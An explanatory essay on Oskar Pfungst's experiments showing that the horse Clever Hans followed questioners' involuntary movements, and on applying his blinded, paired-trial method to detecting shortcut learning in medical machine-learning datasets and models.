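# Pfungst's method for testing whether a performance rests on the intended cue

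## The horse that seemed to calculate

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that became famous in 1904 for answering questions in arithmetic, spelling, music and the calendar, mostly by tapping with a hoof. That autumn Oskar Pfungst, a co-worker of the psychologist Carl Stumpf at the city's Psychological Institute, tested him under controlled conditions for several weeks. Hans answered correctly only when he could see somebody who knew the answer. He responded to small movements which that person made without noticing, and could not count, read or calculate.

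Pfungst showed that the horse was not doing arithmetic. His method remains useful because anyone who tests an animal, a person or a computer program faces the same problem. A right answer shows only that the subject got the information somehow, perhaps in a way that has nothing to do with the skill being tested.

### Lessons in a courtyard

Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, an unmarried former mathematics teacher between sixty and seventy years old who owned an apartment building in the north of Berlin. Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911) describes the exhibitions von Osten gave at about noon each day in the paved courtyard. He charged nothing, and visitors could walk right up to the horse. Von Osten had spent three years teaching an earlier horse, which died, and then four teaching Hans.

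The horse answered mainly by tapping out numbers with his right forefoot, sometimes adding a last tap with the left. He nodded for yes, shook his head for no and for zero, and turned his head to indicate up, down, left and right. He also walked to people or objects that a questioner named, and fetched a cloth of the right colour from a row on the ground. Von Osten had assigned numbers to most other things, so that taps could stand for musical notes, playing cards and letters. For spelling, a chart gave each letter a row and a place in that row, so five taps and then one meant "s".

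With this code Hans appeared to do arithmetic. Asked for two fifths plus a half, he tapped nine and then ten, and he also gave the factors of 28. He seemed able to tell the time to the minute and to work out the date of the following Friday if the eighth of the month fell on a Tuesday. He also seemed to read German in small letters, recognise people from old photographs, and know which note to drop from a chord to make it pleasant. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14, and the zoologist Karl Möbius declared in a newspaper that he was convinced the horse could count and solve problems.

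Von Osten taught all this much as a primary school would. He set one wooden pin in front of the horse, gave the command to raise the foot, said "One!", and guided the foot with his hand so that it tapped once. He moved on to two pins, then three, until Hans would start tapping at the question "How many are there?" alone. To teach addition, he set up five pins and covered three with a cloth. Hans tapped twice and von Osten said "two". Von Osten then lifted the cloth, Hans tapped three more times, and von Osten said "and three", stressing the "and". He taught multiplication and division with a school counting frame. He did not drill every sum, and said that Hans had to discover the multiplication table for himself. When Hans got new sums right, von Osten took this as proof that the horse had grasped what numbers are.

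Von Osten rewarded right answers with bread or carrots and used no whip. The horse got the reward for tapping the right number of times, whether it had counted the pins or found some other way of knowing when to stop. Pfungst thought the second way was much easier to learn. The pins, the balls on the frame and the spoken words changed from lesson to lesson, and the words meant nothing to the horse. The only constant was a slight movement the teacher made when the count was complete. On his account, von Osten honestly tried to educate the horse and failed, and the horse's skill was a by-product of that attempt.

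Von Osten could have caught the mistake himself if he had ever asked Hans something he had not yet taught him. Stumpf suggests the cube root of 729, Pfungst the logarithm of 1000 or the value of Chinese coins. Hans would have answered at once, which patient schooling could not have explained. But von Osten never went on to five until he was sure of four, and he blamed most failures on the horse's stubbornness or moods. Hans also did badly when the questioner did not know the answer. His admirers put this down to his sensitivity, saying that he noticed the questioner's ignorance and lost respect for him.

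### Thirteen men looking for a trick

By the summer of 1904 the newspapers were full of rival theories about Hans. Some writers credited him with an enormous memory but no understanding. Others suspected a trick in which von Osten signalled with his slouch hat, his long coat, his eyes or the hand going into the pocket with the carrots. Still others proposed smell, body heat, "suggestion" or rays from the brain. From July, anyone who accused von Osten of fraud also had to accuse Carl Georg Schillings, a well-known zoologist and traveller in Africa. Schillings had come to the courtyard as a sceptic, learned to handle the horse, and begun to get right answers with von Osten away.

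On 3 September Stumpf publicly recommended an investigating commission. Thirteen men met on 11 and 12 September, for more than four hours each day. They included the circus manager Paul Busch, the director of the Berlin zoo, a sensory physiologist, a veterinarian, two educators and Stumpf himself. Stumpf remarks that the commission "had been delegated by no one". The members asked only whether the questioner was helping the horse on purpose. Stumpf compared the group to a court of honour for von Osten and Schillings.

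On the first day, the members each watched a different part of von Osten. One watched his head, another his eyes, and others his right and left hands, while Busch, who knew the tricks trainers use, watched his whole body and the spectators. Hans gave days and dates, did sums and counted rings on a rod. He passed every test, and nobody saw a sign. Busch then asked for a session with no other member watching, in which Hans picked out coloured cloths, spelled two words and walked up to a man whose photograph he had just seen. Hans got nearly everything right, and Busch still saw no sign.

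The next day they took von Osten out of the horse's sight. Another man asked the questions while von Osten stood back to back with him, bending forward so that the questioner's body hid him. Von Osten called out now and then to let Hans know he was there. Hans made very few errors. Then von Osten went into the stable, and one of the members, Count zu Castell-Rüdenhausen, went on asking alone. Hans solved all his problems correctly.

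The hidden-master series is fairly good evidence against a trick by von Osten, since he could not have signalled to the horse with his hat while he was in the stable. It is weak evidence about what Hans was using, because the new questioner had set a simple sum, knew the result, and stood in full view of the horse. The commission had replaced one person who knew the answer with another. Apart from five trials with a number that von Osten had not heard, it did not try to control who knew what.

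Thirteen people watching could rule out only the signs that human eyes pick up. In its report of 12 September, the commission went beyond the question of tricks and also excluded unintentional signs, but only those "of the kind which are at present familiar". Stumpf later explained that the commission excluded these because a sign of the circus type looks the same whether or not a man gives it on purpose, so Busch would have caught it either way. That reasoning does not cover unfamiliar signs. In effect, the commission assumed that the horse could see no more than Busch could. Stumpf admits that he himself was not expecting a movement at all and had in mind something like an involuntary whisper, since he could not believe that a horse saw what escaped the circus manager.

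The observers' failure to find a signal had at least three possible explanations: Hans could think, he was following a sign too small for them to notice, or he was following one through a sense they were not checking. More observation of the same kind could not have shown which was right. To find out, somebody had to change the information available to the horse and see whether his answers changed. Many readers nonetheless took the report to mean that thirteen reputable men had certified a thinking horse, which it never claimed.

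Stumpf began the detailed investigation on 13 October 1904, with Pfungst conducting the experiments and Erich von Hornbostel keeping the records. They worked several hours at a time, about four times a week, until 29 November. Stumpf's short report is dated 9 December 1904. Pfungst delayed the full account while he did further laboratory experiments on people, and it was published in German in 1907 and in English translation in 1911. The tests on the horse took place in 1904, though they are often dated to 1907. When von Osten learned the result, he forbade further experiments and went on exhibiting Hans.

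### Subject, tester, cue, channel

The same four terms apply to Hans and to every later case of the kind. The *subject* is the animal, person or model whose performance is under test. The *tester* is whoever or whatever sets the task and may know the answer. Hans's tester was von Osten or a visitor; in other cases it may be a dog's handler, a dataset's creators, the writer of a prompt, or another model. The *intended cue* is the information the subject is supposed to use, such as the numeral on a card or the lung in an X-ray. Any other information that correlates with the right answer is an *unintended cue*.

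Testers give some unintended cues without meaning to and usually without noticing. These are *involuntary cues*, and they include the movements that Hans followed. Other unintended cues don't come from a person. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) repeats a story, based on a personal communication and not a published experiment, about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences of colour, even though rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint. A *channel* is a path by which the answer could reach the subject, such as sight, sound, smell, the wording of a question or the way somebody collected the data. The rats' experimenters were thinking of colour vision and left the channel of smell open.

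In machine learning, an unintended cue is called a *shortcut*. A typical model is trained on examples labeled with the correct answers and adjusted until its outputs match them, but nothing in this procedure specifies which part of an example the model should use. Suppose a fruit grower wants a program to pick out bruised apples from photographs. His staff photograph the sound apples in the morning and the bruised ones in the late afternoon, when the light is yellower. The model may simply learn that yellow light means a bruise. It will then do well on the photographs the grower set aside for testing, because they were taken on the same days with the same difference in light, but it will fail when he installs it under a lamp. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from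 them.

Researchers have not settled on one formal definition of shortcut learning, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part provides information about the answer that the core part does not, but it no longer does so once the model is in use. This definition would exclude Hans, because the numeral on a card settles the answer completely and the questioner's movement adds nothing to it, yet the horse followed the movement. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, has a definition that fits Hans better. It calls a correlation spurious if it links the answer to a feature that is irrelevant to the task as people intend it, however strong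 the link, and says a shortcut exists only when a model bases its decisions on such a feature. Finding a spurious correlation in a dataset therefore does not show that a given model relies on it. The survey also treats the "Clever Hans behaviour" of models as the same thing as a shortcut, though it describes the horse as reading facial expressions, whereas Pfungst found mainly movements of the head. In *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), an audit of clinical speech recordings, the "Clever Hans effect" likewise means strong performance from features that have nothing to do with the task.

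Medicine's standard protection against involuntary cues is the *double-blind trial*. Some patients get the drug and others an identical-looking dummy, and neither the patients nor the doctors who treat and assess them know who got which. A third party keeps the list until the end. A doctor who does not know which treatment a patient got cannot reveal it by tone or manner, or let it bias his judgement of who has improved. Pfungst's tests apply this blinding only to the people around the horse, who must not know which numeral he is shown, because the horse himself has to see the numeral to read it.

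## Listing who knows the answer and how it could reach the subject

To keep the answer from the people around the horse, an experimenter first has to find out which of them know it and how it could pass from them to the horse. The questioner is the obvious source, but anyone the horse can see could also give the answer away, so the list should include bystanders. During one series of questions about dates, Pfungst noted that the questioner did not know the right days of the week, but Hans's keeper, who was present, did.

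Pfungst also listed the senses by which the answer could reach Hans. He put sight first, which very large blinders could block. Hearing would be harder to block, because he did not trust ear-caps or cotton to keep sound out, even if Hans tolerated them. His list also included smell and the skin senses, and he allowed for the possibility of an unknown sense of the kind that lower animals seemed to have.

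### Five kinds of trial

When von Osten showed Hans a card with an 8 on it, Hans could have got the answer by reading the card or by watching von Osten, who knew the answer. He would have tapped eight times in either case.

More trials in which the questioner knows the answer don't help to distinguish a horse that can read from one that watches the questioner. Suppose both get 95 per cent right. Each correct answer is then equally probable from either horse, so even a thousand of them don't change the odds. If the questioner instead holds up a card he has not looked at, with a number from 1 to 10, the reader still gets 95 per cent right, while the watcher has to guess and gets about 10 per cent. A single wrong answer is then 18 times as probable from the watcher as from the reader (90 per cent against 5), and two in a row are 324 times as probable.

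The intended cue can be present or absent, and the tester may or may not know the answer, which gives four kinds of trial. In a fifth kind, the cue indicates one answer while the tester has a different one in mind. The table shows what to expect from a subject that uses only the cue, only the tester, or both, following whichever is available.

| Trial | Uses only the cue | Uses only the tester | Uses both |
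|---|---|---|---|
| Cue present, tester informed | Right | Right | Right |
| Cue present, tester ignorant | Right | Chance | Right |
| Cue absent, tester informed | Chance | Right | Right |
| Cue absent, tester ignorant | Chance | Chance | Chance |
| Cue and tester in conflict | The cue's answer | The tester's answer | A mixture, or the answer of whichever is stronger |

A subject that only follows the tester will fail when the tester doesn't know the answer, and a subject that only uses the cue will fail when the cue is removed. Running both trials therefore distinguishes all three subjects.

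A conflict trial distinguishes a horse that only reads from one that only watches the questioner, but it can't distinguish a horse that can't read from one that can but always defers to the questioner. Conflict trials therefore measure what the subject relies on. Finding out what it can do unaided requires a tester who doesn't know the answer. If the cue is also absent, every subject should score at chance, and a better score means that the list of channels is incomplete.

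The table leaves out a subject that needs both the intended cue and the tester. Von Osten's admirers believed in roughly such a horse, one that could calculate but would not do so for a man it did not respect. It would fail with a questioner who did not know the answer, just as a horse that only watched the questioner would. Only the trial without the numeral separates the two, because the watching horse would still tap the right number, while the calculating horse would have nothing to read.

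Pfungst wrote that if Hans failed when nobody knew the answer, this would show that the horse depended on some stimulus from the questioner or the surroundings, which would then have to be found. He thought that success under the same condition could come only from a rational process and would vindicate von Osten completely. That second inference is reliable only if the list of people who know the answer is complete.

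A subject can also fail because the new procedure confuses it. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, recall a test in which an experimenter hides a treat in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs did badly, and early researchers concluded that they could not keep track of a hidden object. Later work found that the container had distracted the dogs, so they tracked it instead of the treat. The trial in which the tester knows the answer but the intended cue is absent gives some protection against this mistake. A horse upset by any change in routine should do badly in that trial too, whereas a horse that watches the tester does well.

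### The people who knew the label

In machine learning, the tester's role belongs to everyone who knew the answer when they collected the data, wrote the question or typed the prompt. Most of them are no longer involved by the time anyone runs the test. Von Osten's movements could reveal the answer only while he was in the courtyard, but a doctor who suspected a melanoma years ago may have left a trace in the photograph that every later model can detect. Blinding the engineer who runs the test does not help, because the trace is already in the file.

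A ruler in a skin photograph can be a trace of a clinician's suspicion. Clinicians place a small scale beside a lesion to record its size, and *CAMEO* (2026), a study of skin-cancer models, explains that they measure the lesions that worry them. This is about as close as a dataset comes to von Osten's involuntary movements, because someone who has half made the diagnosis visibly acts on it without meaning to tell anyone. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) cites work by Winkler and colleagues that found bias from these rulers. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found that a model that takes both images and text had picked up the blue and purple ink dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy.

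The story of the worried doctor is plausible, but anyone drawing up a list has to count cases to learn how strong the link is in a given dataset, and even which way it runs. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) cites earlier research in which rulers tended to appear with benign lesions. In its own counts from the ISIC collections, large public sets of skin images, the share of pictures with a ruler differed between benign and malignant lesions by a factor of only about 1.4. Black frames around the picture were a much better clue, appearing in about 26 per cent of malignant cases and 5 per cent of benign ones.

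The camera can be a clue to the diagnosis even when nobody knows it. Suppose one clinic sees mostly cancer patients, another does routine checks, and each has its own equipment. *CAMEO* describes how the difference in equipment shows up in pictures taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. The dermatoscope darkens the edge of the image, and the shape of the dark ring varies between devices and so between clinics. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists similar clues from other fields, including the hospital that took a chest X-ray and the maker of an MRI scanner.

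When one such channel is closed, a model may use another. Dartmouth Health describes research on models that seemed to predict from knee X-rays whether people drank beer. The researchers found that such models often relied on differences in X-ray equipment or on markers of the clinical site. They tried to remove these cues, with only marginal success, and the models learned other hidden patterns.

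Recording conditions can reveal the answer in much the same way as cameras. If a team records patients on a ward and healthy volunteers in a quiet office, the hum of the ward distinguishes the patients' recordings even when nobody is speaking. In a hospital record, the clue may be a missing value, such as a temperature that a nurse didn't take because the patient looked well.

In a written test, the person who knows the answer is the one who writes the options. A physics teacher may add a qualification to the correct option to make sure it is strictly true, then quickly write three short wrong ones. A model that always picks the longest option will beat chance on this test without using the question. Someone writing a prompt can give the answer away more directly in how they word the question.

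Sometimes the unintended cue is another feature of the patient's tumour. *AI Cancer Tools Risk “Shortcut Learning”*, from Technology Networks, describes a University of Warwick study of more than 8,000 patient samples from four types of cancer. A model meant to detect a mutation in the gene BRAF from microscope images might instead learn to detect microsatellite instability, which often occurs with the mutation. When the researchers measured accuracy within subgroups, such as tumours with the instability, it fell substantially. For some tasks the models scored just over 80 per cent, while tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assign, gave about 75 per cent.

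In machine learning, testing within those subgroups is like using a tester who does not know the answer. If every tumour in the group has the instability, a model cannot use it to tell which ones have the mutation. An experimenter can get the same effect by balancing the cue. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) used artificial marks that correlated with the diagnosis in the training images but were equally common in both classes in the test images, so the marks were still visible at test time but no longer gave any information about the diagnosis.

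The other trials have counterparts too. An ordinary test set, drawn from the same source as the training data, corresponds to an informed tester, since the rulers still appear with the malignant lesions. Covering the lesion and leaving the ruler removes the intended cue. Covering the lesion and balancing the rulers removes both cues, and putting rulers only beside benign lesions makes the two cues conflict.

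### Scoring the list with G-AUDIT

A dataset may have dozens of recorded properties, and running every kind of trial on each would take a long time. G-AUDIT, a screening procedure from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, ranks the properties by risk. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, preprint 2025, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026) describes the procedure. A property, such as the clinic or the patient's age, is dangerous when it is associated with the label and a model can also recover it from the input. G-AUDIT measures these two conditions separately.

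The score for the link with the label is called *utility*. It is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before looking at the attribute, and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose half of 1,000 skin images are malignant, and rulers appear in 60 per cent of the malignant ones and 20 per cent of the benign ones. The uncertainty starts at 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss, and knowing whether a ruler is present lowers it to about 0.88 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.12 bits. Even with this small value, a model that checked only for rulers would be right 70 per cent of the time. G-AUDIT also adjusts the mutual information for chance, because an attribute with many possible values can match the labels by luck. This step needs only the labels and the recorded attributes,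 not a model.

The other score, *detectability*, is the mutual information between the attribute's true value and the value predicted from the input. G-AUDIT trains a separate network to make this prediction, for example to predict the year of a photograph from the photograph. It trains on all but one part of the dataset, predicts the attribute for the part left out, and repeats this until every image has a prediction from a network that never trained on it.

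If rulers usually appear alongside melanoma, a network can seem to detect rulers by recognising melanoma, even when no ruler is visible. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023), the forerunner of G-AUDIT, demonstrated this with an artefact that did not exist. The researchers left the images unchanged and invented artefact labels that correlated with the diagnosis. Networks predicted these labels well above chance, but the apparent detectability disappeared once the researchers controlled for the diagnosis.

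G-AUDIT therefore trains a separate predictor within each diagnosis when the disease affects the input, as a melanoma affects a photograph. When the input affects the outcome, G-AUDIT uses a single predictor for everyone, because separating patients by outcome can make unrelated factors appear linked. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of patients who died. If both wounds and disease can kill, a dead patient without wounds is more likely to have had a disease, even if the two are unrelated in the population.

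The optional last step estimates how much damage an attribute could do. The researchers add a fully detectable artificial mark to the images, vary how closely it goes with the label, and train a disease model on each version. They then run conflict trials, testing each model on images where the mark goes with the wrong label. They measure performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen malignant case above a randomly chosen benign one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The fall in AUC approximates the worst case for a real attribute with the same utility.

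Drenkow and colleagues applied this to the 25,331 training images of the ISIC 2019 skin collection, leaving out those with missing attributes. The riskiest attributes were year of collection (utility 0.052, detectability 0.862), image height (0.050 and 0.887) and image width (0.048 and 0.865). These are unrelated to cancer but can indicate which camera or clinic produced the image. The network could still detect an image's original size even though the researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions before the audit. Age had a utility of 0.035 but was hard to detect, at 0.112. Skin colour was easier to detect, at 0.424, but had a utility of zero. For the highest-ranking attributes, the estimated worst-case fall in AUC was about 0.2.

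In a task to recognise stigmatising language about patients in 5,201 passages from medical records, clinical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex for two of the three kinds of language. This does not rule out race and sex as cues, because the obstetrics patients were all female and about 95 per cent of the paediatric patients were Black. In a task to predict death from 34,386 intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature.

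The ranking depends on the dataset. *Data AUDIT* ranked skin colour second among its concerns in HAM10000, a smaller collection of skin images from two sites, behind image source and ahead of rulers and ink. But in ISIC 2019, skin colour carried no information about malignancy.

There is fairly good evidence that the two scores predict harm when researchers plant the cue themselves. Pavlak and colleagues found that performance fell further as utility rose, and that among artefacts of equal utility, the more detectable ones did more damage. But neither score involves the disease model intended for use, so Drenkow and colleagues treat the results as hypotheses. They also checked trained cancer models by freezing each model and retraining only its last layer to predict the year. This shows what information the model's internal features contain, but not whether the diagnosis depends on that information.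 *ICON decomposition* (2026) instead audits the trained network to find which concepts it relies on.

G-AUDIT also can score only attributes that someone has recorded. Its ISIC audit had no column for rulers, so the best-known shortcut in skin images could not appear in the ranking. Experts still have to extend the list by looking at the images and asking staff how they took them. They also have to judge which high-scoring attributes are legitimate, since a real symptom will score well on both measures.

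### A list for an invented X-ray classifier

Suppose a hospital group wants a model to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays. The group has 1,000 labelled test images, half with pneumonia and half without, from a city hospital and an outpatient clinic. After talking to the staff, the developers draw up this list. The fifth column gives the score of a model that used only the piece of information in that row.

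| Information | What ties it to the diagnosis | With pneumonia | Without | Right from this alone | In the image? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy patch in the lung | The disease | 450 | 50 | 90% | Yes |
| Portable machine | Ward staff X-ray the weakest patients in bed | 350 | 100 | 75% | Yes |
| Referral note asking about pneumonia | The doctor's suspicion | 400 | 150 | 75% | No |
| Monitoring leads on the chest | The nurses' worry about the patient | 300 | 150 | 65% | Yes |
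| City hospital's lettering | The city hospital gets sicker patients | 310 | 190 | 62% | Yes |
| Patient over 70 | Older people catch it more often | 280 | 200 | 58% | Partly |
| Letter marking the left side | Nothing | 500 | 500 | 50% | Yes |

The patch is the intended cue. The referral note is as informative as the portable machine, but it poses no risk as long as the model gets only the image. It would become a serious risk if the developers later added the text of the record to the input. The side marker is harmless here because every image has it, although *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* names such markers among the known shortcuts in X-rays. The doctors should decide whether the model may use age.

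That leaves the portable machine as the first thing to test, and the developers already have the images they need. In 250 of the 1,000, guessing the diagnosis from the machine would give the wrong answer: 150 patients with pneumonia had their X-ray on the fixed machine, and 100 without it had theirs on the portable one. A model that uses only the machine gets all 250 wrong, while one that uses only the patch gets about 90 per cent of them right, provided the patch is equally visible on both machines. A third model might get 735 of the other 750 right but only 165 of these 250, which would also give it an overall score of 90 per cent.

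## Withholding the answer from the questioner

Pfungst had to keep people standing beside a horse from knowing the answer, and each task needed its own arrangement, whereas the developers of the X-ray classifier can find their 250 telling images by sorting files. Pfungst called a trial in which nobody present knew the answer *procedure without knowledge*, and one in which the questioner knew it *procedure with knowledge*.

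To find out whether the horse Hans could read numerals, Pfungst turned the cards so that Hans could see them and no person could. Hans got 8 per cent of 49 such trials right, against 98 per cent of 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number. In one run, von Osten was the questioner. When the card showed 8, Hans tapped 14 before von Osten knew the number and 8 afterward. When it showed 10, he tapped 17 before von Osten knew and 10 afterward.

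To test reading, Pfungst hung up a row of placards and asked which one had "Hans" or "Stall" written on it. The questioner knew the word but had not yet worked out its place in the row, which was the answer Hans had to give. Hans failed all 12 of these trials. Once the questioner had worked out the place, Hans answered correctly in all 14 trials.

In the addition test, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and they asked Hans for the sum, which only he could know. He got 3 of 31 right. The men repeated each sum at once, now knowing the result, and he got 29 of 31 right. In the test with the counting frame, the questioner turned his back on the balls. Hans failed all eight times, but succeeded all eight times when the questioner knew the number. He gave seven balls as 9 and later as 14, and six as 12 and then 10, errors that Pfungst thought were too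 large to come from miscounting.

For the spelling test, Pfungst deliberately avoided learning the positions of the letters on von Osten's chart, except for "a", which came first, and "s", which he had asked about on purpose. He whispered "Arm", "Rom" and "Hans" to the horse, and Hans gave "a" and "s" correctly but got every other letter wrong. Later Pfungst looked up the letters of three more words, which took 32 numbers to spell, and Hans tapped them all without a mistake. A bad mood is unlikely to explain the earlier errors, because Hans got right exactly the two letters whose positions Pfungst knew.

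| Task | What the questioner did not know | Right without knowledge | Right with knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals on cards | The number | 4 of 49 | 41 of 42 |
| Words on placards | The word's place in the row | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | The other man's number | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Counting balls | How many there were | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Remembering a number or weekday | What someone had just told the horse | 2 of 10 | Not reported |
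| Finding the weekday of a date | The weekday | 4 of 14 | Not reported |
| Naming a musical note | Which note it was | 1 of 20 | All (number of trials not given) |

The counts for the cards are calculated from Pfungst's percentages. He wrote that Hans got at most 10 per cent right when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans did better than that in the memory and calendar tests, but the seven rows together come to 14 of 144, just under 10 per cent. The horse's keeper, who knew the answers, was present when Hans gave the four correct weekdays.

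Pfungst classed another musical series, on chords, as procedure without knowledge, but it does not belong in the table because the experimenter knew the answers and merely tried not to think of them. This lapse did little harm because Hans got none right, but it would have made the result worthless if he had got them all right.

### Why the trials came in pairs

Before Pfungst, people had sometimes asked Hans a question they could not answer themselves, got a wrong reply and concluded that the horse was a fraud. Pfungst gave these single failures no weight, because Hans might have been tired, sulking or put off by an unfamiliar procedure. He instead alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which the questioner did not. If Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer and recovered on the next trial, a bad mood was a poor explanation, because it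 would have to come and go with the questioner's knowledge. Von Osten also insisted on waiting for Hans to nod that he had understood the question before going on. Hans nodded each time before failing, so von Osten unwittingly ruled out the excuse that the horse had not understood.

When the two kinds of trial alternate, one can disturb the other. When von Osten first saw Hans fail completely in the trials without knowledge, he became so upset that Hans also got the trials with knowledge wrong, always by one tap too many. This interference makes the difference between the conditions look smaller than it is, so it cannot have produced the gap in the table.

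Repeating the same problem at once gives a *matched control*, a trial that ideally differs from the first only in the information under test, here whether the questioner knows the answer. If Pfungst had used one set of sums when the questioner didn't know the answers and another when he did, a defender of Hans could have said that the first set was harder. But the paired trials also differed in their order. The trial without knowledge had to come first, since a questioner who has learned the answer cannot unlearn it. Hans therefore always had an informed questioner on his second attempt, and he may have done better just because it was his second.

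Some of Pfungst's other records suggest that repeating a problem did not by itself help Hans. When asked to add 7 and 1, Hans tapped 11 three times in a row while neither questioner knew the sum, and he answered correctly only when they did. In a public demonstration, Pfungst held up a slate with a 13 on it that he had not seen himself. Hans tapped 5, the crowd shouted "Wrong!", and he kept tapping 5 when asked again. A more careful design would have routinely repeated some problems without the questioner knowing the answer, to measure how much a second attempt helped.

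The slate also shows why Pfungst had to consider the spectators. His rule was that nobody present should know the solution, though in practice spectators who knew it made little difference. Once, when von Osten was away, about twenty interested people knew the answers to 21 problems, but Pfungst, who was asking, did not. Hans got two right. This counts against the newspaper theory that rays from the brain were reaching the horse, since twenty people who knew the answers should have been at least as effective as one.

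The exceptions were people Hans was used to working with or being fed by, and they are enough to justify the rule. In the September commission's five trials with a number von Osten had not heard, Schillings gave Hans the number and left, then von Osten returned and asked for a calculation with it. Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of doing the calculation, and it is no longer possible to tell what these trials measured. Pfungst could only guess that somebody in the yard might still have had the number in mind, since Hans had worked with several of those present. Schillings had also, through a misunderstanding, told Hans in the first two trials to repeat the number for von Osten.

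Grabow, a retired school-board member who had sat on the commission, published contrary evidence, a large number of successes that he believed he had obtained without knowing the answers. Pfungst had no doubt that Grabow's precautions had been inadequate, and he had traced some of his own apparent successes to the same fault. He could not demonstrate this in Grabow's case because Grabow had not described his conditions in enough detail for anyone to check.

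### The odds in the addition test

Hans attempted each of the 31 sums in the addition test under both conditions, so the results can be analysed exactly with McNemar's test. Sums that he got right both times, or wrong both times, don't show which condition suited him better, so the test uses only the sums that he got right exactly once. If the questioner's knowledge made no difference, that one right answer should be equally likely to occur under either condition.

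Hans got 3 sums right when the questioner did not know the answer and 29 right when the questioner did. Pfungst published these totals but not the results for each sum in the two conditions. Hans got only two sums wrong when the questioner knew the answer, so the number he got right only when the questioner did not know it must be zero, one or two.

| Right both times | Right only with knowledge | Right only without | Wrong both times | Probability if knowledge made no difference |
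|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26 | 0 | 2 | 1 in 34 million |
| 2 | 27 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 4.6 million |
| 1 | 28 | 2 | 0 | 1 in 1.2 million |

For the last row, the most favourable to Hans, 30 pairs differ and two of them go the unexpected way. The probability of a split at least as lopsided as this, in either direction, is

2 × (1 + 30 + 435) / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000087

where 1, 30 and 435 are the numbers of ways in which none, one or two of 30 coins can come up heads. The result is below one in a million whichever row is the true one.

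The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, which they probably were not entirely, since Hans could get stuck on 11. Even if this dependence made them equivalent to only ten independent pairs, all going the same way, the probability would still be about 1 in 500. The test cannot separate the effect of the questioner's knowledge from that of the order of the trials. Separating them requires the evidence of the repeated wrong answers.

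### What a guessing horse would score

McNemar's test does not require an estimate of how many answers Hans would have got right by luck, which is needed to interpret the raw percentages. A guesser on a four-option test gets about a quarter right, but Hans could tap any number and did not choose among the numbers evenly. A sixth of his wrong answers to Pfungst were 3. One of his two successes in the memory test was a 3, and his only success in naming notes was the note e, which required three taps.

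The chance level therefore depends on how often each number is the right answer and how often the horse taps it regardless of the question:

chance = p(1)q(1) + p(2)q(2) + p(3)q(3) + …

Here p(3) is the share of problems whose answer is 3, and q(3) is the share of the horse's responses that are 3. A horse that always tapped 3 would score 10 per cent if the cards showed each number from 1 to 10 equally often, and 20 per cent if they showed each number from 1 to 5 equally often.

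When the questioner did not know the answer, Hans's replies depended on who was asking. Count zu Castell asked 17 such questions and got 2, 3 or 4 in reply to 13 of them, whereas von Osten nearly always got very high numbers. Pfungst attributed this difference to how long each man concentrated before he moved. If Castell had asked only problems with answers from 2 to 4, Hans would have looked moderately gifted.

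One way to estimate how often Hans would be right by chance is to shuffle the answers he actually gave among the problems. In the run with von Osten, the unseen cards were 8, 4, 7, 10 and 3, and Hans tapped 14, 8, 9, 17 and 9. The only possible match is between the two 8s, which a random shuffle would pair one time in five. The expected score is therefore 0.2 correct answers in five trials, or 4 per cent, and Hans got none right. The individual answers from the addition test are missing, but even if the chance rate was only 5 per cent, a horse that was guessing would get three or more of the 31 problems right about one time in five. We therefore need not suppose that Hans really added on the three occasions when he was right.

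### Whether Hans could count

Before he gave the results, Pfungst concluded only that a failure would mean Hans depended on some outside stimulus and that "the conclusion that he could think was by no means warranted". After the results he went further: "Hans can neither read, count nor make calculations." This claim about ability does not follow from the earlier one about *reliance*, meaning what the horse's answers depended on.

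A questioner who does not know the answer still bends forward to watch the hoof and eventually straightens up, but at a moment that has nothing to do with the answer. The difference between Castell's low numbers and von Osten's high ones suggests that Hans went on following these movements. Procedure without knowledge therefore left the involuntary cue in place and broke only its connection to the right answer. A horse that could count, but had learned over four years that watching the man brought carrots, would have failed in the same way. As far as Pfungst could tell, Hans never even looked at the things he was supposed to count or read, and this lack of attention to them explains his failures.

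There are still good reasons to doubt that Hans had a hidden talent. He also failed when blinders hid the questioner and he had nobody to follow. More importantly, his performance had been the only evidence that he could count, and the questioner's knowledge accounted for it. It is reasonable to conclude that nobody had shown that Hans could count. This is a weaker claim than Pfungst's, but it is enough to reject von Osten's. A direct test of ability would have to give Hans a reason to use the cards, for instance by rewarding him over many weeks for right answers when the questioner did not know them. Pfungst reported no training of this kind, and von Osten withdrew the horse before even the planned series were complete.

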